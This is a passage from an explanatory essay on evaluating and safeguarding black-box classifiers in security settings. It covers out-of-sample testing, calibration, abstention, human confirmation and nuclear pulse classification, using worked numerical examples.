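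Looking at the image has limits too. The analyst may mistake a good decoy for a launcher, as the model did. She also sees only the images the model marked. Suppose it marks 200 of 100,000 images and misses 40 others that each contain a launcher. If she looks through 1,000 random unmarked images, she has about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the 40.

### Testing on new places and later years

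The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random share of past cases. This makes the test too easy, because crates from the same smuggling ring can end up in both the training and test data. A harder test leaves out a whole region or period. Suppose the customs unit has records from five ports. It trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has left out each port once. The AUCs are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.64. The average is 0.84, but an official who wants to use the model at a sixth port should plan for the possibility of another 0.64 and find out what was different about the port with the low AUC.

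The loss can be very large, as it was when Shaya tested radar networks at new locations. To test across periods, the unit can train on data up to 2023 and test on 2024, then train on data up to 2024 and test on 2025. These tests can't include a trick that smugglers haven't invented yet, and conflict models have lost accuracy after doing well in tests on later years. So the unit has to keep testing the model after it starts using it.

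### Calibration

An agency can correct a black box's scores without understanding them. If 110 of 200 past crates that scored about 0.8 held contraband, the agency should report 0.55 instead of 0.8.

The correction stops working when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.50 was accurate when 5 percent of crates held contraband, and the share then falls to 1 percent. If each kind of crate still looks as it did before, the unit has to multiply the odds by (0.01/0.99)/(0.05/0.95), or 0.19, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.16. The unit would have to open random crates to discover that the share had fallen.

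Calibration also requires many known outcomes. An agency needs the outcomes of about 50 events that a model rated at 70 percent to tell reliably whether such events happen 70 percent of the time or only half the time. It can collect that many for crates in a few days, but probably never for a single government's decisions to go to war.

### Refusing to answer

A model can also abstain, which means that it passes uncertain cases to a person instead of answering. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. In an invented test, a model finds 1,000 possible launchers, of which 660 are real. The agency can choose the lowest score at which the model answers:

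| Lowest score answered | Cases answered | Coverage | Real launchers among them | Precision | Real launchers left for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 100% | 660 | 66% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 80% | 600 | 75% | 60 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% | 500 | 83% | 160 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 40% | 360 | 90% | 300 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20% | 190 | 95% | 470 |

Raising precision from 66 to 95 percent cuts coverage to a fifth of the cases and leaves the other 800 for analysts to examine. At two minutes each, that takes about 27 hours. If nobody has time to examine them, the agency misses the 470 real launchers among them.

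The precision figures hold only while new images resemble the test images. If the enemy puts out 50 decoys that all score above 0.9, the model answers 250 cases at that threshold instead of 200, and precision falls from 95 to 76 percent.

A high score is therefore not enough, and the model should also abstain when an image is unfamiliar. One method is to measure how far the network's internal numbers for the new image are from those for the closest training image. The agency sets a limit that 99 percent of ordinary test images fall within, and the model rejects anything beyond it, including 1 percent of ordinary images. This might have caught some of the vehicles that Shaya's networks misidentified because the radar viewed them from a new angle. It is less likely to catch a good decoy, which is meant to look familiar. Analysts should look at the rejected images early, since one of them may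 show a new type of launcher.

### Human confirmation

Requiring a person to confirm each output helps only if she has evidence of her own. An imagery analyst can check the output against the picture, but an analyst who sees only a score for how likely someone is to be a courier, and the phone records that produced it, has little basis for disagreeing. Grote cites studies in which faulty outputs misled clinicians, and in which junior clinicians deferred to the model. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation, a distinction that assumes the human check works.

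An agency can test whether an analyst catches false flags by mixing 20 known false ones into every 200 she reviews. If she rejects 19 of them, her confirmation is evidence that a flag is correct. If she rejects only five, the agency is mostly relying on the model and should judge the system by the model's error rate alone.

### Nuclear signals

Some signals fall between tables and raw data. Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that can indicate an earlier nuclear test. Each decay produces an electrical pulse in a detector 81 feet underground, but a light switch or a phone call can produce one too. A raw pulse, like a row of pixels, is hard to interpret, but experts already know which of its features matter. The laboratory's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) lists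 pulse shape, timing, duration and place of origin among the features that the scientist Emily Mace uses.

Mace, Ward and Aalseth (2018), in *Use of Neural Networks to Analyze Pulse Shape Data in Low-Background Detectors*, compared a neural network with a simple method based on pulse shape, which can give false positives where the two kinds of pulse overlap. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Enhanced Detection of Nuclear Events, Thanks to Deep Learning* (2018) reports these results:

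| Test | Network | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pulses, agreement with an expert | 100% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 pulses, classified correctly | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| The 400 hardest of those 10,000 | 386 | 14 |

Nearly all of the difference in the second test comes from the 400 hardest pulses. On the other 9,600, each method made fewer than ten mistakes. The conventional method is therefore good enough for most pulses, and the laboratory could use the network only for those in the overlap. The first test can't show that the network is better than experts, because an expert supplied the answers.

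The network's inputs were features of each pulse, so a person could understand them but not how the network combined them. An explainable boosting machine could use the same features and might have achieved much of the network's improvement over conventional methods, but the researchers compared the network only with those methods.

Carreau, Matta and colleagues (2026), in *SINAPSE*, combined several safeguards in a network that tells neutrons from gamma rays. Both kinds of radiation make certain liquids flash, but more of a neutron's light arrives late. Physicists therefore divide the charge in the early part of the resulting electrical pulse by the charge in the whole pulse. To use invented numbers, a gamma ray might give 90/100 = 0.90 and a neutron 80/100 = 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 separates them. In a weak pulse, noise can easily move the ratio across the threshold.

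The researchers trained their network on strong pulses, which the ratio identifies reliably, and added noise to imitate weak ones. They excluded any signal less than about three times as strong as the noise. They could check some of the weak pulses independently, because gamma rays that come straight from the source travel at the speed of light and their arrival time identifies them. A weak pulse that arrives later could be either kind of particle. The network's probabilities were well calibrated, and SHAP indicated that it relied on the parts of the pulse that physicists would expect. SHAP is more useful here than for a customs score because the physicists had an established theory to compare its results with.

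Staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory demand more of a model that judges whether a country has a nuclear weapon. In the laboratory's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves says such a model must at least give explanations, so that people can check its conclusions and correct for gaps in its training. The laboratory has recorded millions of pulses, but few countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, so test results can't replace explanations in this case.

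### Learning from a black box

An agency can also use a black box to improve a readable model, even if it never deploys the black box. In the earlier customs example, the best rule list caught 40 of 50 smuggled crates and the 500 trees caught 43. The unit can use 43 as a benchmark, because the trees must have used something in the data that the rules miss. An officer can read the files on the crates that only the trees caught. If most of those crates had a slightly low price and a new buyer, the unit can add a rule for that combination and test it on new crates. If the trees had caught only 40, the unit would have less reason to look for more rules.

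The benchmark can be too high if the black box is exploiting an error in the data, as the random forests did in the civil war studies. The officer should therefore be able to say why a new rule makes sense before the unit adopts it. The nuclear laboratory is unusually well placed to look for a new rule, because the network was right and the conventional method was wrong on at least 372 of the 400 hardest pulses. Mace could look through those pulses for a shared feature, and if she found one she could name and measure, the laboratory could add it to the conventional method.
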